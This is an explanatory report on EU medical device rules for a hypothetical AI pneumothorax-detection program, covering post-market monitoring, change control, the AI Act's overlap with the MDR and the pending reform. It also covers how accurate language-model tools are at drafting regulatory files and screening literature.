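For now, item 6 of the pneumothorax program's declaration names only the MDR. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 as the date the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems start to apply to AI in products already regulated by laws such as the MDR. From then on, a new program of this kind would need a declaration naming both laws.

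A single declaration is convenient for hospitals, but it ties the two assessments together. If the company had all its clinical evidence but lacked a document the AI Act requires, it couldn't truthfully sign and would have to delay the launch.

The company may never need the combined declaration, because the European Commission (2025) has proposed changing the AI Act's list of product laws as part of its reform of the device regulations. The European Parliament's health committee largely kept the proposal but amended it, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

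## Keeping the file true after release

The pneumothorax company's tests show how release 2.3 performed on X-rays taken before launch. Annex III of the MDR requires a plan for checking whether those results still hold once hospitals use the program. This post-market surveillance plan is part of the technical documentation from the start. Annex III of the IVDR requires much the same.

### The plan and the reports

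The plan must cover incidents, complaints, the literature and public information about similar devices. The European Union requires a "proactive and systematic process", so the company can't just wait for hospitals to complain. The plan must also contain thresholds for reassessing benefit and risk, methods for detecting a statistically significant rise in incidents, and a way to trace affected devices. For software, tracing mostly means knowing which hospital runs which release.

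The MDCG published guidance on post-market surveillance, MDCG 2025-10, on 19 December 2025 (Al-Faruque, 2026, *MDCG outlines postmarket surveillance expectations under MDR/IVDR*). Manufacturers must feed surveillance findings back into risk management, clinical evaluation and the technical documentation (OpenRegulatory, 2026, *MDCG 2025-10*). For example, if hospitals see 130 false flags per 1,000 images instead of the expected 78, the company has to revise hazard H-19, repeat the worklist replay and correct the waiting times in its clinical evaluation report.

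The plan includes either post-market clinical follow-up (PMCF) or a justification for leaving it out. Annex XIV Part B describes PMCF as a continuous process that updates the clinical evaluation. The manufacturer plans how it will collect clinical data on the marketed device and puts the results in a follow-up report, which becomes part of the clinical evaluation report. The MDCG has issued templates for the PMCF plan (MDCG 2020-7) and the PMCF report (MDCG 2020-8).

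The pneumothorax company promised the notified body a test on 200 more pneumothoraces on portable films within a year, so that test belongs in its plan. A department that takes 100 chest X-rays a day sees about two pneumothoraces daily, a fifth of them on portable films. It would need 500 days to collect 200, so the company has to recruit at least two hospitals of that size.

The IVDR counterpart, post-market performance follow-up, is in Annex XIII Part B. Its listed methods include ring trials, in which several laboratories examine the same specimens. A ring trial would suit the biopsy software, whose grades varied with the scanner.

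Manufacturers summarise their findings in a surveillance report or, for higher classes, a periodic safety update report. The safety update report also gives the conclusion on benefit and risk, the main follow-up findings, the sales volume and an estimate of how many people use the device.

| Class | Report | Update at least |
|---|---|---|
| MDR I; IVDR A and B | Surveillance report | When necessary |
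| MDR IIa | Periodic safety update report | Every two years |
| MDR IIb and III; IVDR C and D | Periodic safety update report | Every year |

Manufacturers submit the reports for class III devices and implants to the notified body, as Team-NB's *MDR Certification Process* (2026) explains. The pneumothorax company only has to make its report available. The Commission has proposed that manufacturers of devices in the higher classes update their reports less often, every two years after the first year, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025).

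The MDR sets no fixed interval for updating the clinical evaluation report of a class IIb device. MEDDEV 2.7/1 suggests yearly updates for devices that carry significant risks or are not yet well established, which is sensible here. The IVDR requires yearly updates to the performance evaluation report for class C and D devices.

The company must report some events without waiting for the next periodic report. If a patient dies and the company suspects that a missed flag contributed, it must report the death to the authorities within 10 days.

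### How accuracy changes while the code stays the same

The images a network receives can change after release, even if its weights stay the same. A hospital may buy an X-ray machine that processes images differently. If the hospital becomes a trauma centre and X-rays more patients in bed, the network's overall sensitivity would fall even if it performed as before on each type of film. If doctors began to diagnose obvious cases by ultrasound, the remaining X-rays would include a larger share of difficult cases.

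De Vries and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, ran a commercial program on stored mammograms from 55,916 women in a British screening programme. After a software upgrade on the mammography equipment, the program flagged about three times as many women for further tests, although nobody had changed the program itself. It needed a separate threshold for each version of the equipment's software. The study was retrospective, so the program's results did not affect the women's care.

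American incident reports also suggest that input data deserve attention. Lyell, Wang, Coiera and colleagues (2023), in *More than algorithms*, analysed 266 safety events involving machine-learning devices in the US Food and Drug Administration's database from 2015 to October 2021. Problems with the data entering the device contributed to 82% of the events. Only 7% involved how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to cause harm. About 16% of all events caused harm.

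The recall data also come from the US. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) linked 60 of 950 authorised devices to 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. A recall here can be a software correction, and the fault may be unrelated to the neural network.

Neither study gives a failure rate, because the number of patients examined with each device is unknown. Both probably undercount missed diagnoses. A radiologist notices when a program crashes, but may not think to report a single missing flag, particularly when the instructions warn that the program misses some cases.

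### A monitoring rule for the pneumothorax program

The easiest indicator to track is the share of images the program flags, because it requires no diagnosis. At a prevalence of 2%, a department with 100 X-rays a day should see about 10 flags a day. A threefold rise like the one in the mammography study would be obvious within a day or two. But if sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, flags per 1,000 images would drop only from 96 to 94, and nobody would notice. The company therefore also needs to know which patients had a pneumothorax.

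The best obtainable outcome is the radiologist's report, which usually arrives within a day. A radiologist reads every image, so if the report describes a pneumothorax on an unflagged image, the program has missed it. The company waits seven days before counting a case, because a CT scan, a chest drain or a corrected report may change the diagnosis. (The MDR doesn't oblige hospitals to share these outcomes, so the company has to agree on this in its contracts.)

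If the program and the radiologist both overlook a pneumothorax, it appears in the count only if someone finds it within those seven days. A second radiologist reading a random sample of unflagged images would catch more of these cases. But only about 2 in 904 unflagged images show a pneumothorax, so finding ten would take about 4,500 extra readings.

Errors in extracting diagnoses from the reports can also make the program seem less accurate than it is. Suppose a text search wrongly counts 0.5% of the reports without a pneumothorax as positive, for instance because it misreads "no pneumothorax". Out of 1,000 images, this adds about five false cases to the 20 real ones, and the program will have flagged almost none of the five. Its measured sensitivity would drop from 90% to about 74% even though its performance had not changed. A person should therefore check every apparent miss, which at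 this error rate means only six or seven reports per 1,000 images.

With those checks in place, the company counts the program's misses in each successive group of 100 confirmed pneumothoraces at each hospital. It expects 10. At 16 or more it investigates, and at 20 or more it also asks the hospital to switch off the flags until it has found the cause. The binomial distribution gives the chance of reaching each limit:

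| True sensitivity | 16 or more misses | 20 or more misses |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 85% | 43% | 11% |
| 80% | 87% | 54% |

The rule is good at detecting a fall to 80% but poor at detecting one to 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 85%, the company would need about 250 confirmed cases, which would take about four months to collect at two a day. Collecting 100 cases takes 50 days, so with the seven-day wait, a fall to 80% would typically go unnoticed for about two months. In that time, the program would miss about 10 more pneumothoraces than usual at that hospital.

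Pooling results across hospitals would speed up the count but could hide a local problem. If sensitivity fell to 60% at one of ten equally busy hospitals, the pooled figure would drop only from 90% to 87%. The company pools only portable films, because it takes 250 days to collect 100 pneumothoraces on them at a single hospital. It compares the pooled sensitivity with the portable-film baseline of 77.5%.

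A hospital completes about seven groups of 100 a year, so even if sensitivity stays at 90%, it has roughly a one in four chance of at least one false alarm each year. This is acceptable as long as investigations start with simple checks, such as whether the hospital has a new X-ray machine or more portable films. The baseline could also be wrong, since the 90% comes from a test with a stricter reference standard and has a margin of error. If several hospitals reach the limit soon after launch, the company should question the 90% figure before it looks for drift.

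### Which changes the notified body must hear about

A confirmed fall in accuracy usually leads to a software change, and the duty to report that change depends on the type of certificate. The pneumothorax company's certificate covers its quality system, so under Annex IX the company must tell the notified body about any substantial change it plans to that system or to the range of devices covered. Class III devices and most class IIb implants also have a certificate for the product itself, and the notified body must approve any change to these devices that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use.

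The MDR doesn't define "substantial", so it is unclear whether a retrained network in class IIb counts. For the information to submit, Team-NB refers to a paper by NBCG-Med, the notified bodies' coordination group. Manufacturers sometimes turn to MDCG 2020-3, which treats a changed algorithm as significant and a corrected error as minor. But in that guidance the MDCG (2020) deals with older devices sold under the previous directives, and doesn't cover how manufacturers submit changes to a notified body or how the notified body assesses them. The company should therefore agree on criteria with its notified body before it needs them. A cautious reading gives this:

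| Change | Documents to revise | Class IIb program | If it were in class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix for a wrong time in the log file | Fault list, tests, release record, declaration | Record the reasons; no notice | No approval |
| Portable threshold lowered from 0.30 to 0.25 | Also requirements, risk file, accuracy test, worklist replay, clinical evaluation, instructions | Notify and wait for a reply | Approval |
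| Network retrained on new data | Also data description, labelling and training records | Notify and wait for a reply | Approval |
| Extension to patients aged 12 to 17 | Also intended purpose, classification, surveillance plan; nearly the whole file | Notify and expect a further assessment | Approval, after a further assessment |

The company can check whether a bug fix has changed the network's output by running both releases on the same stored images and comparing the scores. If any scores differ, perhaps because the fix also changed how the program rounds brightness values, the company has to treat the fix as a change in performance.

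Changing a threshold takes one line of code, but it alters sensitivity, the number of false flags and waiting times. The company also has to test the new threshold on new images. Retraining can raise overall accuracy while making the network worse on a small group, so the company should compare the old and new networks case by case as well as in total.

For the new patient group, the company would even have to reopen its literature search, which excluded 17 papers because they covered only children.

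Several small changes can add up to a large one. When a manufacturer renews a product certificate, the European Commission requires it to list all changes since the last certification, including those the manufacturer never notified. These renewal rules apply to certificates that expire on or after 25 November 2027. A company with only a quality-system certificate would also benefit from keeping this list.

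The Commission's new time limits for notified bodies also cover changes. The notified body will have 30 days to approve the change or decide that it needs further assessment, 90 days for that assessment and 20 days to supplement the certificate if necessary. Together these steps can take 140 days, not counting up to five interruptions during the first two. If the monitoring rule takes two months to reveal a problem, more than six months could pass before hospitals receive a corrected threshold, plus the time needed to develop and test it.

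### Changes assessed in advance

A manufacturer could shorten this wait by specifying a change before certification, together with the test it must pass. The notified body would assess this predetermined change with the rest of the file. The pneumothorax company could propose the following:

The company may set the portable threshold anywhere between 0.20 and 0.30. Before each change, it tests the new value on at least 200 portable films with pneumothorax and 800 without, none of which it has used before. The lower end of the 95% Wilson interval must be at least 85% for sensitivity and 80% for specificity. In the worklist replay, the average wait for unflagged images may increase by no more than 5 minutes.

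A plan to "retrain periodically to improve performance" would be too vague for the notified body to assess. The extension to teenagers would not fit in a plan either, because it changes the intended purpose.

MDCG 2025-6, which answers questions about how the device regulations interact with the AI Act, accepts predetermined changes for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release (MDCG, 2025). Such a change is not a "substantial modification" under the AI Act if the notified body has assessed it and the technical documentation describes it. The MDCG adds that it should not be treated as a change to the certified device under the MDR or IVDR either. The manufacturer must specify the change clearly, state the performance it initially expects, and describe how it will validate and manage later changes.

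This helps the pneumothorax company less than it seems to. Its network is locked and learns nothing between releases, so a strict notified body could say the answer doesn't apply. The company could reasonably reply that a locked network, tested before each change, is easier to control than one that keeps learning. But the guidance isn't binding, and the MDR has no procedure for predetermined changes. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* advises manufacturers to test each change separately under the AI Act and the device regulations.

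The Commission's reform proposal would add predetermined change control plans to the device regulations. Notified bodies would have to sort changes into those a manufacturer may make without prior notice, those it may make without prior approval and those that need approval. Where appropriate, the manufacturer and notified body could agree on a plan, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). The European Parliament is due to vote on the reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Until the reform becomes law, the company should get its notified body's written agreement before relying on a predetermined change.

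## What the AI Act adds, and the pending reform of the device regulations

The pneumothorax company signs its declaration in June 2027 under the MDR alone. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers AI in many industries, and its duties for high-risk systems are due to start applying to software like the company's on 2 August 2028. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, amended the act. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the amended wording. A separate pending proposal would exempt medical devices from most of the act.

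### When medical software is high-risk

Article 6(1) sets two conditions. The AI system must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I of the AI Act, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment. Annex I lists both the MDR and the IVDR, so the answer usually depends on whether the device needs a notified body. The MDCG sets this out class by class in MDCG 2025-6, its non-binding guidance of June 2025, written jointly with the member states' Artificial Intelligence Board. For software, the result is:

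| Device | Notified body? | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
|---|---|---|
| MDR class I | No | No |
| MDR class IIa, IIb or III | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR class A | No | No |
| IVDR class B, C or D | Yes | Yes |
| Made and used within one health institution | No | No |

Because Rule 11 leaves so little software in class I, nearly all diagnostic software that uses machine learning is high-risk under the AI Act. That status doesn't change the software's class under the MDR or IVDR.

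The 2026 amendments narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude AI used solely for purposes such as service efficiency or user assistance, unless a failure would endanger health. The pneumothorax company can't use this exception by arguing that sorting a worklist is a matter of efficiency, because its program is itself a device and not a component of one. The exception could help the maker of a CT scanner that uses AI to predict when a part will wear out.

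Annex III lists further high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage. The pneumothorax program arguably falls under this annex too. Where both annexes apply, the MDCG expects Annex I alone to prevail, so the company follows the MDR's assessment procedure. The MDCG's answer on in-house software covers only Article 6(1), so a hospital that builds its own triage program should also check Annex III.

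The AI Act calls the manufacturer the "provider" and the hospital the "deployer". A radiologist is a user under the MDR but not a deployer, because the hospital operates the system under its own authority.

### The AI Act's requirements and the MDR file

Articles 9 to 15 contain the main requirements for high-risk systems. The pneumothorax company already meets many of them:

| AI Act | Status | Already in the company's file | To add |
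|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Mostly covered | Risk file; test criteria set in advance | Risks to fundamental rights |
| Article 10, data governance | Partly covered | Sources, labelling and separation of the data sets | Original purpose of collecting personal data; examination for bias; known gaps |
| Article 11, technical documentation | Mostly covered | The file under Annexes II and III of the MDR | Remaining items from Annex IV of the AI Act |
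| Article 12, logging | New | A basic technical log | Automatic records for tracing how the system behaved |
| Article 13, instructions | Mostly covered | Purpose, inputs, warnings, sensitivity by type of film | Computing resources; how to read the logs |
| Article 14, human oversight | Partly covered | A radiologist reads every image; usability tests | Measures against over-reliance; a way to stop the system |
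| Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Mostly covered | Accuracy test; security records | Protection against manipulated training data and images designed to fool the network |

Annex IV of the AI Act lists what the documentation must contain. Most of its nine items have an obvious place in the MDR file:

| Annex IV item | Status | Place in the MDR file |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Covered | Device description |
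| 2. Development, data, oversight, testing and security | Partly covered | Design and test records, plus the computing resources used for training and an assessment of human oversight |
| 3. Monitoring, functioning and control | Partly covered | Instructions and risk file |
| 4. Why the performance metrics are appropriate | Covered | Test protocol and clinical evaluation plan |
| 5. Risk management | Mostly covered | Risk file |
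| 6. Changes during the life cycle | Covered | Release records |
| 7. Standards applied | Covered | Requirements table, with AI standards added |
| 8. Declaration of conformity | Covered | Declaration, extended to both laws |
| 9. Monitoring after release | Mostly covered | Post-market surveillance plan |

The AI Act uses "validation data" to mean tuning data, a usage the IMDRF advises against. Under the act, the company's tuning images are validation data, while the images behind the report called VAL-03 are testing data, so the file should define both terms at the start.

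**Data governance.** Article 10 adds little work for the pneumothorax company because it followed the notified bodies' questionnaire. The article adds much more for a company that did not, because it legally requires much of what was previously only recommended. The data must suit the intended purpose, represent the patients well enough and contain as few errors and gaps as possible. The labels need not be perfect, so the pneumothorax company can use the 50 images on which two radiologists disagreed if it documents how it resolved the disagreements. It must also record that the hospitals originally collected the X-rays to treat patients.

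**Logging.** Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help to identify risks, monitor the system after release and detect substantial modifications. If a hospital reported a missed pneumothorax on a portable film, a useful log would show when the image arrived, which release analysed it, whether the field for the type of machine was blank, which threshold applied and what score the network gave. A score of 0.28 against a threshold of 0.30 would mean that the network narrowly missed the case. If the log had no entry for the image, then the image never reached the program, and retraining the network would not help.

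The most trivial fault in the company's list of software changes, a wrong time in the log file, would matter more under the AI Act because nobody could use that log to reconstruct the order of events.

**Human oversight.** Stating that a radiologist reads every image is a good start but not enough. Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, disregard its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. For the pneumothorax program, the danger is that a missing flag reassures the radiologist. The clinical evaluation already lists this as an assumption to test, so the same study with radiologists can provide evidence for both laws.

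The MDCG treats oversight as a possible risk control, but warns that more human intervention isn't always safer. For example, a highly autonomous surgical system should not let a person interrupt a critical step if that would leave the patient at risk.

**Fundamental rights.** The MDR protects health and safety, while the AI Act also covers rights such as freedom from discrimination. Suppose the program had found 131 of 140 pneumothoraces in men (94%) but only 49 of 60 in women (82%), figures invented like the others for the program. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 24 percentage points. The company would first check whether portable films made up a larger share of the women's images than of the men's. If that didn't explain the gap, the company would have to address it in the risk file both as a clinical weakness and as possible discrimination.

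A company can find such gaps only if it knows which group each patient belongs to. Hospital archives usually record sex but often not ethnic origin, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The AI Act allows providers to use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. The 2026 amendments put this rule in a new Article 4a.

The AI Act is also more explicit than the MDR about what the instructions must contain. They must state the level of accuracy, any known circumstances that may affect it and, when appropriate, the performance for specific groups. Instructions that left out the lower sensitivity on portable films would be hard to defend under this wording.

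### One file and one assessment

Article 11(2) requires the company to draw up "a single set of technical documentation" with the information that both laws demand. Article 8(2) also lets providers integrate testing and reporting into their existing procedures, and the MDCG strongly encourages this. The company can add columns for Articles 9 to 15 to its requirements table and cite the same reports where they cover both laws.

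Article 17 lists thirteen aspects of the quality system, including data management and an accountability framework for managers and staff, which the company can likewise add to the system it already has. Small and medium-sized companies may also present the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission must create and notified bodies must accept. The form does not shorten the MDR part of the file.

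There is also only one conformity assessment. According to the MDCG, the device's class determines the procedure, and the notified body includes Articles 8 to 15 and parts of Annex VII of the AI Act in its review. Those parts of Annex VII could change the review considerably because they allow the notified body, where necessary, to examine the training and test data, demand further tests and, if it isn't satisfied with the manufacturer's tests, carry out its own. Under the MDR alone, notified bodies usually rely on the manufacturer's results.

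But the sampling rules stay the same, so if a manufacturer has many class IIb programs in one group, the notified body would not read most of the programs' data governance records.

The AI Act adds a duty to analyse, where relevant, a system's interactions with other AI systems after release. A hospital might run a second program that moves chest X-rays with misplaced breathing tubes up the same worklist. Each program could perform as tested, but each flagged image would wait longer as the two programs together flagged more images. The company's replay of past worklists, which assumed a single program, would then overstate the time saved.

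Hospitals also have to monitor how the system operates and, where relevant, inform the manufacturer. They do not have to send it every confirmed diagnosis, so the manufacturer still needs contracts to obtain the diagnoses for its monitoring rule.

### The law after the 2026 amendments

The current dispute centres on the difference between the two sections of Annex I of the AI Act. Articles 9 to 15 apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, but not to those under the laws in Section B, which covers products such as cars and aircraft. Regulation 2026/1744 kept the MDR and IVDR in Section A but postponed the duties for Section A products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. MDCG 2025-6 still gives the old date.

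The amendments also address duplication. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where a Section A law already gives equivalent or higher protection, as long as this does not reduce the overall level of protection. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027. Risk management is an obvious candidate because the MDR already regulates it thoroughly, while logging is a poor candidate because the MDR has no equivalent duty.

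Systems already on the market before 2 August 2028 come under the AI Act only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. The MDCG points out that "placing on the market" refers to each individual product, not to a type of product. On that reading, a copy of release 2.3 installed in 2027 can stay in use, but an identical copy supplied to another hospital in September 2028 must comply. Retraining the network could also count as a significant change and bring older installations under the act. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

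### What the Commission has proposed

On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform of the device regulations, COM(2025) 1023. The reform is meant to simplify the rules and reduce the burden on manufacturers, according to the European Parliament's summary (2025). It would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws.

| Subject | Law in December 2026 | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
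| Place in Annex I of the AI Act | Section A | Section B |
| Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act | Apply directly from 2 August 2028 | Would not apply directly |
| Rule 11 | Diagnostic software is in class IIa or higher | New wording that puts some software in a lower class |
| Certificates | Valid for at most five years | No fixed five-year limit; periodic reviews instead |
| Clinical evidence | Narrow definition of clinical data | Broader definition, with more room for non-clinical data |

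Under Article 2(2) of the AI Act, only the classification rule in Article 6(1), Article 60a and the final provisions in Articles 102 to 112 apply to Section B products. Three further articles, on testing AI under a regulator's supervision, apply only if the product law has incorporated the AI Act's requirements. For vehicles and aircraft, for example, the final provisions require the Commission to take the requirements for high-risk AI "into account" when it adopts detailed rules on AI safety components. Manufacturers therefore have no direct duty to keep logs or examine their data for bias until the Commission writes one into the rules for their products. Hospitals would also lose their duties as deployers of high-risk devices.

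The new Rule 11 would affect which devices are high-risk under the AI Act, even if devices stayed in Section A. A program that moved from class IIa to class I would no longer need a notified body, and so would no longer be high-risk under Article 6(1). Its manufacturer would then be free of both the outside review and the AI Act's main requirements. This is unlikely to happen to the pneumothorax program, because a tension pneumothorax can kill. Its class would depend on whether the output's weight in the decision still counts under the final wording. If only the seriousness of the condition counted, the program could move up to class III.

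Ending five-year certificates would remove paperwork that often repeats what the notified body already knows, and Trevino lists this change among those commentators mention most. For machine-learning software, it would also remove a fixed occasion for the notified body to review many small changes together. Periodic reviews could serve the same purpose if they covered the accumulated changes as well as the latest one.

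A broader definition of clinical data could settle whether the results of a test on stored X-rays qualify. The pneumothorax company would then no longer have to defend VAL-03 against the objection that it wasn't a clinical investigation. The company would still need evidence on how radiologists respond to the flags.

The Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026, the day the TÜV-Verband, the German TÜV Association, issued a statement on the vote. RAPS reported that the committee largely kept the Commission's text. The full Parliament is due to vote later in December. The proposal becomes law only when Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have both adopted the same text.

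### The dispute over Section A and Section B

MedTech Europe welcomed the reform as a whole and wants a single regulatory pathway for medical AI, through the device regulations. Its *Revision proposal is first step towards fixing Europe’s complex Medical Devices* (2025) attributes certification bottlenecks, fewer products for patients and unsustainable pressure on small companies to structural faults in the present system. The AI Act adds to that pressure because, even with a single file, a company has to judge each software change against both the AI Act's concept of "substantial modification" and the MDR's concept of significant change, which are defined independently.

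EU Reporter's *‘Let me be very clear, there will be no compromise on safety’* reports that the health commissioner, Olivér Várhelyi, argued before the Parliament's health committee that Europe can cut red tape without weakening patient safety. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, also supports simplification. Its *Proposal for a Regulation* adds that companies need legal certainty and that notified bodies should be consistent in their practice.

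Health Action International, a non-profit that campaigns on access to medicines, CPME, which represents Europe's doctors, and the TÜV Association (TÜV-Verband) all oppose removing devices from the AI Act's direct requirements. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, issued in September 2026 as EU health ministers met in Dublin, the TÜV Association points out that the Council and Parliament had agreed only in May to keep medical devices fully within the act. It sees the reform as a way to reopen that decision on the pretext of cutting bureaucracy. After the committee's vote, it warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. As in the dispute over sampling, the association's members have a financial interest in the outcome.

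The opponents' best support comes from the member states' own guidance, in which the MDCG states that the MDR and IVDR "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems". A careful manufacturer and a strict notified body can cover most of these risks through the general duty to follow the state of the art, as the pneumothorax company did. But a manufacturer that refused to examine its data for bias could then argue that no binding text required it to.

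Team-NB is concerned about the delay in designating notified bodies. An authority has to confirm that a notified body has the necessary expertise in AI before that body can assess devices against the AI Act. If too few have been designated by August 2028, manufacturers with finished files could be unable to get them assessed. This would harm small companies most, because they are less able to wait for their first sale. The risk is a good reason to speed up designation or postpone the duties again, but not in itself a reason to abolish them.

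The argument about duplication is weaker since the 2026 amendments, because Article 2(13) lets the Commission remove overlapping duties while keeping devices in Section A. How much it will remove won't be known until it adopts the detailed rules. Moving devices to Section B would be simpler for manufacturers, but it would treat the duties that the MDR covers well the same as those it hardly mentions. Logging and bias checks would then depend on later rules with no guaranteed content.

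The company can't wait for the outcome of the reform to start work. Most of the missing text would take a few weeks to write, but logging requires changes to the software, new tests and agreements with hospitals about where to store the records. If the company put off logging because it expected the move to Section B, and the reform then stalled, it could not lawfully supply the program to new hospitals from August 2028. Even under the MDR alone, the log would help the company investigate missed cases.

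## How drafting tools work and how accurate they are

Whatever happens to the reform, the pneumothorax company has to write a requirements table, a risk file, a clinical evaluation report and a declaration, and keep them up to date. Drafting tools can do part of this work. The simplest tools supply only headings, while the most autonomous ones search the literature and write a report on it with little human input.

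### From blank template to agent

A blank template contains headings and instructions, and a person supplies every fact. The template may leave out a required topic or cite an outdated standard, but it can't generate a false test result.

Some companies link the template to a product database. Someone enters the program's name, release, risk class and certificate number once, and a script copies them into the declaration, the instructions and the other documents. The same entries always produce the same text. This prevents contradictions between documents, but a wrong certificate number in the database will appear in every document.

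A language model can also write the sentences around these entries. It generates text piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation of the prompt and the text so far. If the prompt contains the test report, the correct figure is usually a likely continuation. Without the report, the model may produce a typical figure instead. Since a whole file may be too long for one prompt, many tools cut the documents into short passages and give the model only those that best match the question. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026), for example, describes a tool that cuts device documents into passages of 1,400 characters and retrieves six for each question. If the results for portable films were in a passage the tool did not retrieve, the model would assess the program's sensitivity without them.

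An agent is a language model running in a loop with access to tools such as a literature database. At each step, the model selects an action, and the result becomes part of the next prompt. *Vibe Medicine* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of more than 1,000 "skills", which are text files that give medical agents instructions for particular tasks. One skill covers technical documentation and clinical evaluation reports under the MDR and IVDR, as well as declarations of conformity. Wu and colleagues give no accuracy figures for it and want qualified people to review every draft. Their paper, from April 2026, gives August 2027 as the AI Act deadline for medical devices, but the July amendments moved it to 2028. If a skill file contained the old date, every draft would repeat it until someone corrected the file.

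### One sentence on its way through an agent system

Suppose an agent system drafts the pneumothorax company's clinical evaluation report, including this sentence about Study B, one of the invented papers in its literature review:

> In a study of stored X-rays from three countries, comparable software flagged 88% of pneumothoraces.

An error can enter at each step:

| Step | What the system does | Possible error |
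|---|---|---|
| Search | Builds a query and sends it to databases | The query lacks a term that Study B uses, so the paper never appears |
| Screening | Compares the title and abstract with the criteria | The system rejects Study B, or accepts a study of CT scans |
| Full text | Downloads the paper | The file is a different paper by the same group |
| Extraction | Finds the result and a supporting quotation | The 88% is the specificity, or applies only to fixed machines |
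| Appraisal | Judges the study's quality and relevance | The system overlooks how little the paper says about portable machines |
| Writing | Turns the data into a sentence with a reference | "Comparable software" becomes "the software", or the reference names the wrong authors |
| Update | Revises the text after a change | The company changes its criteria, but the old sentence stays |

*ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system that covers the steps up to extraction. The system searches PubMed, arXiv and OpenAlex, so the company would still have to run the Embase search its protocol requires. The screening agent gives a reason and a supporting quotation for each exclusion. If the system can't find that quotation in the title or abstract, it flags the paper for human review but leaves it excluded. If this happened to Study B, the study would be lost unless someone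 followed up the flag, and the finished text would not show that it was missing.

During extraction, ReviewPilot labels a value "verified" if it finds the accompanying quotation in the PDF. It doesn't check whether the quotation supports the value. If a study contained the words "specificity was 88%", the agent could quote them exactly but record 88% as the sensitivity, and the value would still be labelled "verified".

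A tool can quote a source exactly and still misinterpret it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested three tools on 102 articles that mention a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. Codex and Claude quoted word for word every time, and NotebookLM did so in 94 of 101 quotations. But when judging whether an article discussed the term substantially or only in passing, Codex was right for 35% of the articles, NotebookLM for 36% and Claude for 67%.

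### How much of the evidence concerns device files

Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from systematic reviews, which search for, select and combine all the studies on a question. This evidence applies fairly well to the literature section of a clinical evaluation report, which involves much the same steps. It applies less well to risk files and internal test reports, which are usually confidential and follow each company's own format.

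Four studies used device material. Suzuki tested whether models give the same assessment of device documents twice. Li, He and colleagues (2026) extracted facts from American device summaries in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. Two older studies are closer to EU practice. Veeva's *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Medtech Regulatory Affairs* (2024) includes a test on EU software guidance, and di Bello (2024) had ChatGPT draft two questionnaires for MDR files in *Enhancing regulatory affairs in the market placing of new medical devices*. None of the four studies scored a complete MDR or IVDR file.

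*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay and Adler, 2026) outlines a more direct test for safety files, though so far it is only a proposal. The test would compare a tool's output with experts' analyses of the same device, count missing hazards and unsupported claims, and measure the time needed for review.

### Literature screening

In screening, a missed study does more harm than a wrongly included one, because someone will probably discard an irrelevant paper later, but nobody reads a paper the tool has rejected. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this difference. The company's search found 412 papers, of which 19 were eligible. A tool that rejected all 412 would leave the report with no literature, yet its accuracy would be 95%, because it would be right about 393 of them.

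Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *MetaSyn* when they gave AI systems the questions behind 86 published meta-analyses and a collection of 140,585 articles. The best search placed 91.7% of the eligible articles among its top 200 results. GPT-5.4 then wrote reports from these results that named only 48.4% of the eligible articles, although its screening accuracy was 95.1%. Even when given only eligible articles, GPT-5.4 named just 48.0% of them, so a better search would not have solved the problem. It had to select articles and write the report in one step, using only titles and abstracts, but a version with a separate screening step also accepted only 49.0% of the eligible articles it had retrieved.

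The otto-SR system did much better in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. On 32,357 citations from five reviews, it found 96.7% of the eligible studies and correctly rejected 97.9% of the others. Graduate-level researchers found 81.7% and correctly rejected 98.1%. At these rates, otto-SR would miss an average of 0.6 of the company's 19 papers, and a researcher would miss 3.5. If misses were independent, otto-SR would have about a 53% chance of finding all 19, and a researcher about 2%. According to the UBC Wiki, otto-SR used GPT-4.1 for screening, which is older than GPT-5.4, so a newer model doesn't guarantee better screening.

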